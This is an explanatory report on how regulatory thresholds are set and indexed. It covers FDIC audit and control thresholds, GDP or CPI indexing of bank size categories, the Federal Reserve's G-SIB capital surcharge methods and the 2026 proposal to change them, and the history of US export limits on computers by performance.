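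For the audit requirement, however, the FDIC matched the number of banks covered in 1993 rather than the share. A $1 billion threshold covers about 1,000 banks, as the original threshold did. But there were about 14,000 banks in 1993 and there are far fewer now, so 1,000 is a much larger share of the total. If the agency had also matched the number for financial controls, that threshold would have stayed near $1 billion. Both methods are defensible, but they give very different results, and the agency used each where the resulting threshold was higher than, or close to, what adjusting for inflation would have given.

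A better defense of the $5 billion figure is that banks above it hold about 89 percent of the industry's assets, slightly more than the 86 percent covered after the 2005 change. If the aim is to protect the deposit insurance fund from large losses, the share of assets matters more than the number of banks. More than 700 banks no longer have to report on their controls, and about 780 no longer need an audit under the rule, although state law or stock market rules still require one from some of them. Before the change, 52 percent of the banks below the audit threshold got an audit anyway.

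For later years the formula is simple. The FDIC multiplies the starting threshold by the rise in the CPI-W, the consumer price index for urban wage earners and clerical workers:

new threshold = starting threshold × (CPI-W now / CPI-W at the start)

The FDIC adjusts some of its asset thresholds for inflation every two years, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8 percent since the last adjustment. It generally rounds the result to two significant digits, but calculates the next adjustment from the unrounded figure so that rounding errors don't build up. If prices rise 3 percent a year, the $1 billion audit threshold becomes $1.061 billion after two years, which rounds to $1.1 billion. After four years it is $1.126 billion, which still rounds to $1.1 billion. Falling prices never lower a threshold, but they reduce the next increase.

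The change takes effect even if the FDIC fails to publish it, so it can't be delayed the way the Treasury's review of the cash threshold was. A future board could still repeal the formula through a new rule. Billingsley's (2025) memo to the current board, *Adjusting and Indexing Part 363 and Certain Other FDIC Regulatory Thresholds*, explained that staff moved the date of future adjustments from April 1 to October 1 to fit most banks' financial years.

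The FDIC received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from community banks that supported the change. Many commenters wanted the agency to go further. Suggestions for the audit threshold ranged from $750 million to $15 billion, and many commenters asked for a $10 billion threshold for the financial controls requirements. Others wanted the FDIC to average a bank's assets over several quarters, so that one unusual reporting date would not push it over a threshold, but the agency kept the single date.

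The objections were fewer but more serious. Some commenters warned that banks without audits might file unreliable financial reports, which supervisors use to judge whether a bank is sound. Another said many small increases could add up to substantial deregulation and asked the FDIC to monitor and report on the effects. The agency replied that its thresholds preserved the rule's historical coverage. That reply addresses how many banks the rule covers but not the reliability of unaudited reports, which will become clear only when some of those banks get into trouble.

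### Prices or GDP

Several commenters wanted the FDIC to index asset thresholds to nominal GDP and keep indexing to consumer prices for sums that concern individuals, such as the size of a theft that bars someone from working at a bank. The FDIC saw some advantages in this but preferred a single index for simplicity.

The choice of index matters more for large banks. Nominal GDP had grown 41.8 percent since the Fed last updated its categories, according to the Risk Quantum analysis *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The CPI-W rose about 27 percent over roughly the same period.

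| Category threshold set in 2019 | Raised with CPI-W | Raised with nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $127 billion | $142 billion |
| $250 billion | $318 billion | $355 billion |
| $700 billion | $889 billion | $993 billion |

Under the GDP-adjusted thresholds, five banks would leave Category III, and Synchrony and Flagstar would fall below the lowest threshold. Flagstar is the new name of New York Community Bancorp, which needed about $1 billion from outside investors in March 2024 after unexpected losses on property loans. Its near-failure shows that banks of this size can still get into trouble, though one case isn't enough to determine where the threshold should be.

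Bankers and their allies prefer to index thresholds to GDP. Writing for the American Bankers Association, Mondres (2026) argues in *End the static around bank asset thresholds* that this keeps thresholds in proportion to the economy. He quotes Fed governor Christopher Waller, who says a bank's systemic importance depends on its size relative to the economy. This is a good argument for thresholds that deal with systemic risk, because the failure of a $200 billion bank does less damage in a $31 trillion economy than in a $15 trillion one. It is less persuasive for audit thresholds, because a bank that grows with the economy has more loans to misreport in real terms and can better afford an auditor.

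The starting year matters at least as much as the index. If Congress had indexed the original $50 billion threshold to nominal GDP from 2010, it would have reached about $103 billion by late 2025, close to the $100 billion at which the lowest category starts today. Relative to the economy, growth has undone the 2018 increase at the bottom of the range. Bankers would call this drift, since Congress chose $100 billion as a 2018 figure. Someone who thought Congress had loosened the rules too much could reply that the drift has returned them to their original reach. Indexing from 2019 would restore the looser standard and keep it in place.

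In February, thirteen Republican senators urged the three agencies to make a one-time "catch-up" adjustment to the categories and then index them automatically to nominal GDP (Scott, Crapo, Rounds and colleagues, 2026, *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing*). They pointed out that the agencies had promised in 2019 to review the thresholds periodically but had not changed any of them since. The agencies had not set a deadline for the review. The senators put GDP growth since 2019 at 49 percent instead of 41.8 percent, probably because they counted from an earlier quarter, but either figure would raise the $700 billion threshold to about $1 trillion.

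The senators also argued, as Mondres does, that banks hold back lending to stay below a threshold, but neither he nor the senators name a bank that has done so. The effect is plausible, and raising the threshold every year would reduce it. But even an indexed threshold gives banks some incentive to stay below it.

### Who can move which threshold

The agencies can change many of these figures themselves, but some of the most important are in statutes.

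| Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| $250 billion, where stricter standards become automatic | Congress |
| $100 billion, where the Fed's discretion begins | Congress, though the Fed decides which standards to apply above it |
| $700 billion for Category II | The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC, each in its own rules |
| $10 billion, above which a bank's debit card fees are capped | Congress |
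| $3 billion for the Fed's small bank holding company policy | The Fed, or Congress by ordering it to |
| $1 billion for audits and $5 billion for financial controls | The FDIC, but not below $150 million |

The agencies could therefore move the start of Category III from $250 billion to $355 billion, but the statute would still require stress tests and some other stricter standards for banks between those two sizes. The agencies could relax the details of those standards, but could not exempt the banks from them.

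Bowman has wanted to update the thresholds since at least January 2026, when she called nominal GDP "a simple solution," according to Banking Dive. In February, Bowman (2026) told the Senate that she also supported raising outdated statutory thresholds, which only Congress can change. In June, Bowman (2026) told the House that the Fed was reviewing thresholds throughout its rules to reflect both growth and inflation. She gave the example of Regulation O, which limits lending to a bank's own directors and executives. She said its figures had not changed in decades and now discouraged local business leaders from joining the boards of small banks.

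*Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks expected Bowman to revise the 2019 categories soon and hoped she would index the thresholds to growth. In October the Fed was still planning the change, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). The other agencies' rules also use the 2019 categories, so the agencies need to revise them together.

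The agencies have been indexing thresholds in new proposals, but not always to the same measure. In the capital proposals of March 2026, they used the CPI-W for various thresholds but nominal GDP for the extra capital charge on the largest banks (Federal Reserve, 2026). In June the FDIC proposed raising the line between "small" and "large" banks in its insurance pricing from $10 billion to $30 billion, then indexing it to inflation every four years. Nominal GDP has only about doubled since 2010, so this initial increase, too, is much larger than any index would give.

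The House passed a broad banking bill in July 2026, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026) would have the Fed raise thresholds in Dodd-Frank's financial stability provisions within a year, and again every five years. This would let the Fed change ones that only Congress can change now. Mondres notes that the bill doesn't prescribe a single indexing method, so the effect would depend largely on which one regulators chose. If nominal GDP grows 5 percent a year, a threshold that the Fed updates every five years falls about 22 percent relative to GDP before each increase.

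The bill also shows that the size of a "catch-up" increase can be negotiable. In January its sponsors wanted to raise the threshold for the Fed's small bank holding company policy from $3 billion to $25 billion, according to S&P Global. By July the proposed threshold was $6 billion. Adjusting the $3 billion threshold for inflation since 2018, when Congress set it, would raise it to about $4 billion.

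In February, Senators Katie Britt of Alabama and Ted Cruz proposed indexing the $10 billion threshold for debit card fees to consumer prices. Their proposal would include inflation since October 2009, raising the threshold to about $15.6 billion at September 2026 prices. About 80 banks were above the threshold when Dodd-Frank passed and about 130 are now, according to CU Times' *Cruz Britt bill would raise Durbin cap threshold for community banks* (2026). In July, Britt pressed the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, to make updating the large-bank categories a priority, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Highlights Increased Capital Investment, Urges Tailoring Framework Modernization* (2026). By September she was preparing a wider indexing bill with Republican backing, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee had until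 then focused mostly on cryptocurrency.

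## The capital surcharge on the largest US banks

The eight global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) in the United States must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The Federal Reserve calculates it in two ways. The first compares each bank with other large banks around the world, so it adjusts automatically as the financial system grows. The second applies coefficients that the Fed fixed in 2015 to the bank's dollar amounts, so the resulting surcharge drifts upward with growth and inflation. The Fed now wants to correct that drift, and the main dispute is over its size.

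The surcharge is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. Each percentage point requires a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets to hold another $10 billion of capital. A bank that falls short faces limits on bonuses and payouts to shareholders.

### Two scores for the same bank

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the proposal it published in March, explains both calculations. Method 1 uses twelve indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness with other financial firms, substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services), complexity and cross-border activity. For each indicator, the bank calculates

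weight × (bank's amount / world total) × 10,000

and adds up the results. The world total covers a group of large banks from many countries. Size has a single indicator with a weight of 20 percent, so a bank with 4 percent of the world total gets 0.20 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 80 points for size. If every large bank doubles in size, it still gets 80.

A bank that scores at least 130 points under method 1 is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and is subject to the surcharge. Because the score measures each bank relative to other large banks, the threshold needs no updating for inflation or growth. But if all large banks became more dangerous together, their scores wouldn't change. A self-adjusting threshold for AI models could miss a shared increase in risk in the same way.

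Method 2 determines how much capital a G-SIB needs, alongside method 1. It drops substitutability and adds short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods from markets and large depositors, who may leave quickly in a panic. For the other four categories, the formula is simply

coefficient × bank's dollar amount

The Fed derived the coefficients from the average of the year-end world totals for 2012 and 2013. Method 2 therefore still compares banks with the financial system of more than a decade ago. If a bank's dollar amounts double, these parts of its score double too, whatever happens to other banks or the economy.

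The funding score is instead 350 times the ratio of the bank's short-term funding to its risk-weighted assets, with less stable kinds of funding given more weight.

Each method then converts the total into a surcharge:

| Score | Method 1 surcharge | Method 2 surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
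| 630–729 | 4.5% | 3.5% |

The higher of the two surcharges applies. Banks generally score much higher under method 2, although method 1 looks stricter at the top of the table. Method 1 closely follows the standard of the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel standard. Method 1 still limits how much a bank can gain from changes to method 2, because the bank's surcharge can't fall below the method 1 figure.

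### Why the Fed fixed the coefficients

Under method 1, a bank can shrink and still see its score rise if its foreign rivals shrink faster. A stronger or weaker dollar can also change its share of the world total. In 2015 the Fed wanted banks to know in advance how much capital they would save by, for example, cutting their derivatives business. It therefore fixed the coefficients in method 2, so a bank's score depends only on its own figures. The $10,000 cash threshold is predictable in the same way.

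The Fed acknowledged in its 2015 rule that scores could change over time for reasons unrelated to a bank's systemic risk, and it promised to re-examine the framework periodically. It had also considered automatic indexing to economic growth, but worried that scores would rise in a recession and force banks to increase their capital at an especially bad time.

The 2015 coefficients are still in force more than ten years later. The Fed can change them without Congress because they are in its own regulation, but, as with the Treasury's review of the cash threshold, that power did not lead to a timely update. The Fed proposed other revisions to the surcharge in 2023 but is now withdrawing them.

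### What changed after 2019

Method 1 and method 2 scores moved roughly in parallel from 2016 to 2019, then diverged. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined method 2 scores rose 18 percent, while their method 1 scores fell 3 percent. The banks' balance sheets grew unusually fast during the COVID-19 pandemic, as the government and the Fed put money into the economy and deposits rose. Large banks elsewhere also grew, so the American banks' share of the world total barely changed.

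The Fed concludes that some of the rise in method 2 scores comes from the lack of an adjustment for growth rather than from greater systemic risk. Economic data support this, since US nominal GDP rose by more than a third over the same five years, considerably faster than the banks' scores. The funding score is a ratio and wouldn't be expected to grow with GDP, but even if the other indicators accounted for the entire 18 percent rise, they would have grown by only about 26 percent.

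The stability of method 1 is weaker evidence because it shows only that US banks did not become much more important relative to other large banks, and all of them could have become riskier. A bank that grows by a quarter may also be harder to rescue or wind down, even if the economy has grown faster.

### The 2026 proposal

The Fed would make a one-time correction, dividing the coefficients for size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity by 1.2, and then index them every year. The factor of 1.2 comes from the gap of about 20 percentage points between the growth of method 2 and method 1 scores since 2019. The correction is therefore large enough to close the whole gap, even though the Fed attributes only some of the recent increase to the missing adjustment.

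For the annual index, the Fed would calculate

average nominal GDP in the last three calendar years / average nominal GDP in the three years before the rule took effect

and reduce the coefficients in proportion. If the rule took effect in 2027, the 2028 calculation would divide average GDP for 2025 to 2027 by average GDP for 2024 to 2026. With steady growth of 5 percent, the result is 1.05. A bank with 500 points from the indexed indicators would stay at 500 if its dollar amounts also grew 5 percent. If they grew 8 percent, it would have about 514. Banks would still pay for growing faster than the economy, but not for keeping pace with it.

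The coefficients would stay the same in a year when average growth over three years was negative, which addresses the Fed's earlier concern about raising capital requirements in a recession. This exception would rarely apply. Even when US nominal GDP fell in 2009, its three-year average kept rising. The exception also wouldn't give banks a permanent gain from a slump, because the formula always compares GDP with the same starting years, so the economy would have to recover before the coefficients could fall further.

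The Fed would publish the new coefficients each year without writing a new rule. Banks would find their surcharges slightly harder to predict, since they would have to forecast GDP as well as their own balance sheets. But GDP is easier to forecast than the combined balance sheets of the world's largest banks, and the three-year average smooths out surprises.

The proposal would also narrow the score bands, so that a bank just over a line would face a smaller jump in its surcharge. Many indicators currently use a bank's figures for December 31, which gives the bank a reason to shrink briefly at the end of the year. The Fed cites a 2020 analysis by Jared Berry and two colleagues, which found that US G-SIBs reduced their derivatives at year-end more than other banks did. Under the proposal, banks would instead report daily or monthly averages for these indicators. Temporarily shrinking to lower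 a surcharge is legal, but it resembles splitting a cash deposit to stay below $10,000, and both can be addressed by measuring over a longer period.

### Growth or prices

The Fed also asked for comments on indexing the coefficients to the CPI-W. Its companion proposals on bank capital use that index for other thresholds, so the change would give the capital rules a single index.

The argument for indexing the coefficients to GDP is the one Waller makes about asset thresholds, that a bank's systemic importance depends on its size relative to the economy. A larger economy has more lenders to take over a failed bank's business and more tax revenue to pay for a rescue. If the Fed indexed the coefficients only to prices, a bank's score would rise every year even if the bank grew exactly as fast as the economy.

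However, GDP is only a rough guide to how much damage a bank could do. It doesn't measure whether banks have become more entangled with each other, or whether other firms could take over their payments business more easily than before. The Fed asked about a third option, recalculating the coefficients from the latest world totals. That would follow the original method most closely but, like method 1, it would fail to detect growth in the whole sector.

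The price-based alternative would count inflation from December 2015. The CPI-W rose about 34 percent between then and December 2024, so the initial correction would be a factor of about 1.34, larger than the 1.2 the Fed proposed. If GDP then grew 5 percent a year and prices 3 percent, the GDP-based proposal would take almost six years to produce lower scores than the price-based one, so the choice of starting point would matter more than the choice of index for the first several years.

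The Fed is taking different approaches to different rules. It would index the surcharge to GDP every year and the thresholds in the companion proposals to prices every two years. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), it is also developing a proposal to update dollar thresholds every five years in the regulations it alone controls.

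### Why the banks want 1.91 instead of 1.2

Large banks welcomed the correction but said it was too small. The Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026) asked for a factor of 1.91 in a joint comment letter. The Forum lobbies for the eight G-SIBs, and the Institute represents a wider group of large banks.

Their calculation is simple. Nominal GDP was about $16.42 trillion at the end of 2012, when they say the Fed's calibration begins, and $31.42 trillion at the end of 2025:

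31.42 / 16.42 = 1.91

Suppose a bank gets 600 points from the four categories that the correction covers. The result depends heavily on what the Fed measures and where it starts:

| Basis for the correction | Factor | 600 points become |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two scores since the end of 2019 (the Fed's proposal) | 1.2 | 500 |
| CPI-W, December 2015 to December 2024 (the Fed's alternative) | About 1.34 | About 448 |
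| Nominal GDP, end of 2019 to end of 2025 | About 1.43 | About 420 |
| Nominal GDP, end of 2012 to end of 2025 (the banks' request) | 1.91 | About 314 |

If the bank also has 150 points from short-term funding, and that score doesn't change, its total falls from 750 to 650 under the Fed's factor and to 464 under the banks' factor. In the current bands, its surcharge would fall from 4 percent to 3.5 percent under the Fed's factor and to 2.5 percent under the banks'. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the difference between the two surcharges would be $10 billion of capital.

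The base year accounts for more than half of the difference. By the banks' figures, nominal GDP grew about 34 percent between the end of 2012 and the end of 2019. Counting that growth lowers the bank's score from 420 points to 314. The remaining 80 points of difference come from using GDP instead of the gap between the scores, and from including growth in 2025.

But on the Fed's measure, an earlier base year would change almost nothing. The gap is still about 20 percentage points if the comparison starts at the end of 2014, because the two scores moved together until 2019. The world totals must therefore have grown little in dollar terms over those years. So the American banks were shrinking relative to the US economy, the benchmark for the lobby groups' correction, but not relative to other large banks, the benchmark for the Fed's.

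The lobby groups make a strong argument that if GDP is the right measure for every future year, it should also be used for past years. They also object that the proposed coefficients use data only through 2024, while the annual index counts growth only from a later starting point. Growth in 2025 could therefore be left out.

Their starting point is somewhat generous, though, because the Fed says it used the average of the 2012 and 2013 world totals. Starting from average GDP at those two dates would lower the factor to about 1.87. More importantly, a full adjustment assumes the original calibration was right. Someone who thought the 2015 surcharges were too low could see the drift as a useful correction, just as critics of the 2018 banking law could welcome growth pushing more banks over its thresholds.

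### A negotiated starting year

In June, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave the House Financial Services Committee a less technical explanation for the 2019 starting point. She called it "the compromise that we were able to strike" to win support from other members of the Fed's board (quoted in Basil 2026, a comment letter for Better Markets, a nonprofit that favors stricter financial regulation). She said many of them had thought in 2019 that banks had about the right amount of capital. The board had also discussed going back to 2015, but that would have lowered requirements further than some members were comfortable with.

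This explanation is hard to reconcile with the published one. If the board had measured the gap between the scores from 2015, it would have gotten roughly the same factor of 1.2. Bowman's worry about much lower requirements makes sense only if the board was considering a different measure, such as GDP or prices. The testimony suggests that the board considered the resulting capital requirements as well as the evidence of drift when it chose the factor.

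Better Markets argues that this makes the rule legally vulnerable. Agencies must explain the real basis for a proposal so that the public can respond. Bowman had said in March that the Fed did not start with a target and work backward. Basil wants the Fed to publish its full analysis and reopen the comment period, or withdraw the correction and propose it again.

A compromise on the starting year can be reasonable, since the evidence doesn't identify a single correct factor and a board has to choose one. But if the Fed chose 2019 because it thought capital levels were about right then, it could defend that judgment openly. Presenting the factor mainly as a measurement makes it look more precise than it is.

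### The case against any reduction

Better Markets opposes the one-time cut altogether and thinks surcharges should rise. Its argument begins with the surcharge's purpose, which is to make the expected damage from a G-SIB's failure similar to that from the failure of a bank that isn't systemically important. A G-SIB would do more damage if it failed, so it needs enough extra capital to make failure less likely.

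The calculation depends on which bank the Fed uses for comparison. Basil argues that the Fed should reconsider its choice because the government used its systemic risk exception to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023. If the failure of a bank with $110 billion in assets threatens the system, the reference bank should presumably be smaller. The extra damage from a G-SIB's failure would then look larger, and the surcharge would have to be higher.

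He also cites research by Correia, Luck and Verner covering 160 years of US bank failures. They found that failed banks were almost always weak before depositors ran, which supports requiring plenty of capital. This is a reason to worry more about setting the surcharge too low than too high, though it doesn't establish whether the right factor is 1.2 or 1.91.

These arguments are about how large the surcharge should be, and they don't refute the evidence that method 2 has drifted. The Fed could correct the drift and, as a separate decision, raise the surcharge to reflect what it learned in 2023. Leaving the coefficients alone because surcharges are too low would make the size of the increase depend on inflation and growth.

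Better Markets is more open to annual GDP indexing, but only if the Fed limits each adjustment to 2 percent. The Dodd-Frank Act requires regulators to seek capital requirements that rise in expansions and fall in contractions. Fixed coefficients partly achieve this because banks' dollar amounts grow in expansions. Indexing weakens that effect because it reduces the coefficients fastest when nominal GDP is growing fastest.

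The objection has some merit, especially when inflation causes much of the growth. But in a credit boom, banks usually grow faster than the economy, so their scores would still rise under full indexing. A 2 percent limit would also bring back much of the drift. If the economy and a bank both grew 5 percent a year, the bank's 500 points would become about 668 after ten years, even though its size relative to GDP hadn't changed.

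### Short-term funding divides the banks

All eight banks would benefit from lower coefficients, but the proposed change to the funding score would help some much more than others. The score currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower it by adding risky assets without reducing its short-term borrowing. The Fed would drop this division and multiply the amount of funding by a coefficient equal to about 23 points for every $100 billion.

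For a bank with $400 billion of weighted short-term funding and $1.8 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the funding score would rise from about 78 to 92. For a bank with $100 billion of such funding and $200 billion in risk-weighted assets, it would fall from 175 to 23. The first bank has four times as much funding to lose in a panic, yet its score under the current formula is less than half the second bank's.

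The two formulas give the same result for a bank with about $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America are above that level, so they would get higher funding scores, and the other six banks would get lower ones. Smaller G-SIBs that rely heavily on short-term funding would benefit most, although the method 1 surcharge would limit that benefit.

The change would also correct a calibration error. The Fed meant funding to make up 20 percent of method 2 scores, but it had limited data in 2015 and the share turned out to be about 30 percent. The new coefficient would lower the share to about 20 percent.

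Of every 1,000 points that the eight banks now have, about 710 come from the four dollar-based categories and 290 from funding. Dividing the dollar-based points by 1.2 removes about 118 points. Reducing funding to 20 percent of the new total removes about 142 more, before any effect from the other changes to the indicators. Basil nevertheless calls the 1.2 factor the most significant change for the amount of capital required. The funding change can remove more points yet release less capital because it helps smaller G-SIBs most, and a given cut in their surcharges releases fewer dollars.

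Better Markets strongly supports the new funding measure, including the lower weight, though it opposes the other cut. One disadvantage of the measure is that it uses a dollar amount, which, unlike a ratio of funding to assets, needs adjusting for inflation and growth. The Fed would therefore have to index the new coefficient to GDP along with the others.

### The final vote

Big banks made a last push for changes to the Fed's capital proposals on June 18, when comments closed (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). The Fed seemed receptive to the general case for an update. The opening statement at the board's March meeting on the proposals said that parts of the rules written after the financial crisis "may warrant recalibration" (Federal Reserve, *Open Board Meeting Transcript*, 2026).

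The lobby groups also asked the Fed to cap surcharges at their January 2026 levels until January 2029. A reduced surcharge takes effect the year after a bank calculates it, but an increase takes effect the year after that, so increases calculated under the old formula could still arrive after the Fed has decided to replace it. The cap would avoid raising requirements only to lower them soon afterward, but it would also postpone any increase that reflected a real rise in risk.

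Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to finalize its main capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). She said the surcharge framework would follow the same path shortly (EconoTimes). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026), an investor newsletter that cites the official meeting notice, reports that the board has scheduled its vote for December 10.

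## Performance limits on exported computers and chips

The United States has restricted computer exports based on speed since at least the early 1990s, and no other computing-power threshold in law has as long a record. Unlike the $10,000 cash threshold, this limit rose quickly, increasing almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. But officials rarely worked out what each increase would mean for national security. Since October 2022 the government has also restricted exports of AI chips, and it deliberately made no plan to raise those limits as chips improved.

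A company that wants to export a computer above the performance limit generally needs a license from the Commerce Department. Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so the government uses speed as a proxy for military usefulness.

### A limit that doubled every year

In the 1990s the government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated the figure from a computer's design, without running any software on it.

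From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries that worried officials, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Until 2000, military buyers in these countries faced a lower limit than civilian ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, give the main changes:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers, MTOPS | Limit for civilian buyers, MTOPS |
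|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first two rows show the general definition of a supercomputer, and the rest show the limits for Tier 3. The United States had wanted 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, but Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers, would agree to only 1,500.

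Over the ten years, the average growth factor was

(190,000 / 195)^(1/10) = 1.99

so the limit roughly doubled every year. Starting from the civilian limit of 1996, it grew about 73 percent a year.

Ordinary processors improved more slowly. Intel's 386 chip, launched in 1985, rated about 6 MTOPS, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That is growth of a little over 50 percent a year.

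The limit rose faster than chip performance partly because officials based it on computers with more and more processors. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. They meant the 190,000 MTOPS limit to cover servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

Some lesser thresholds barely changed. Officials repeatedly raised the main limit while overlooking a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on how agencies process license applications. A separate antiterrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS in 2006, although most new desktop computers had reached at least 6,000 MTOPS by 2004. BIS converted the 6 MTOPS threshold to a new unit without raising it.

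### Which limits could the government enforce?

In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a panel on computer technology called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed indexing them to advances in computing. It also wanted controls on each product to expire after a set period unless a government agency objected, so that inaction would loosen the rules. A machine costing $1 million or more might stay under control for ten years, and one costing $4,000 or less for two.

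The government instead kept setting new limits by hand, and for the 1996 change it relied heavily on a study it had commissioned from Stanford University. That study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), examined which computers the government could realistically control. It considered a machine's speed, size and price, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many units the manufacturer sold, and whether the manufacturer sold them directly or through dealers. Thousands of small servers sold through dealers are harder to track than a few room-sized supercomputers.

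They concluded that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that those rated up to 7,000 would become so by 1997. Many American military programs used computers at about 7,000 MTOPS or above 10,000. A useful limit therefore had to be high enough to enforce but low enough to cover the computers needed for important military uses. If ordinary computers became fast enough for all of those uses, no such limit would exist.

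This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the evidence behind the figures was thin. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study gave no empirical support for its claim that these machines were uncontrollable, and hadn't assessed what countries such as China could do with them because the necessary government information was unavailable. Officials also could not explain why they set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study had said that computers below 4,000 were already uncontrollable.

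The 1996 change cut the number of computer export licenses from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military or civilian, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

### The congressional waiting period

The president set the limits, but after those shipments Congress slowed further increases. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of several agencies objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000-MTOPS threshold, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

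The delay applied to this notification level, while the president could raise the ordinary licensing limit immediately. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, put the licensing limit of 28,000 MTOPS into effect in October 2000, but the notification level could not rise to match it until February 26, 2001. Until then, a company could export a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China without a license only if it first gave notice and no agency objected. By the time the notification level reached 28,000, President Clinton had already announced a licensing limit of 85,000.

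A delay matters more when technology improves quickly. If computer performance doubles every year, it grows 41 percent in 180 days and 12 percent in 60. A limit that was right when the president chose it would be well out of date after a 180-day wait.

Computer companies campaigned hard for a shorter congressional review period. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record in July 2000, the Information Technology Industry Council said that its members improved their products about every three months and that Congress got only 30 days to review the removal of items from the list of controlled munitions. The council also told senators it expected to include their votes on computer exports in its annual voting guide. Senator Robert Bennett said some of the computers in question were on sale at Toys "R" Us.

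The industry and the Clinton administration wanted 30 days but accepted 60. The House approved the change by 415 votes to 8 and the Senate by 86 to 11, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (2000). It became law that October. In *Computer Export Controls*, the political scientist Baumgartner (2005) called it a partial victory, because the companies ultimately wanted to escape the whole system. The Computer & Communication Industry Association (2000) had called the focus on MTOPS "pointless." In 2003 the House rejected a proposal to repeal the 1998 act's computer provisions by 217 votes to 207.

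The companies had a good case that 180 days was too long, but less evidence that they were losing sales because of it. Senator Harry Reid, who sponsored the change, said American firms were losing market share to foreign competitors. Yet in 1998 American manufacturers had told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries. The few foreign producers that could compete were mostly in Japan and Europe, where governments had similar controls.

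Senator Fred Thompson, the main critic of the change, worried that China was using American computers to improve its nuclear weapons. He wanted GAO to spend 50 days analyzing each proposed increase, leaving Congress 10 days to act. A later law required GAO to assess the increases, though its reports could come out after the increases had taken effect.

The 60-day wait still applied in 2023. The Commerce Department sent Congress its report on a new limit on January 13, and the limit took effect 60 days later, on March 14. But the United States and 41 other countries had agreed on that limit in December 2021 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. The congressional wait accounted for only two of the 15 months between that agreement and the limit taking effect.

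### Increases without a security assessment

The 1998 act also required the president to state in each report to what extent computers with performance between the old and new limits were available from other countries, list all their potential military uses, and assess how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the reports inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006.

The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. A government-sponsored study listed all 172. Of those, 47 ran on machines rated between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new limit.

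The increase to 190,000 MTOPS started with a letter from an industry coalition. Its members told officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and the president's report named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

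The United States also raised that limit without first getting agreement from the other Wassenaar members. They adopted the same figure the following December, but State Department officials had warned that acting alone could make future agreements harder to reach.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document how they had chosen that year's limit. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would not have needed a license.

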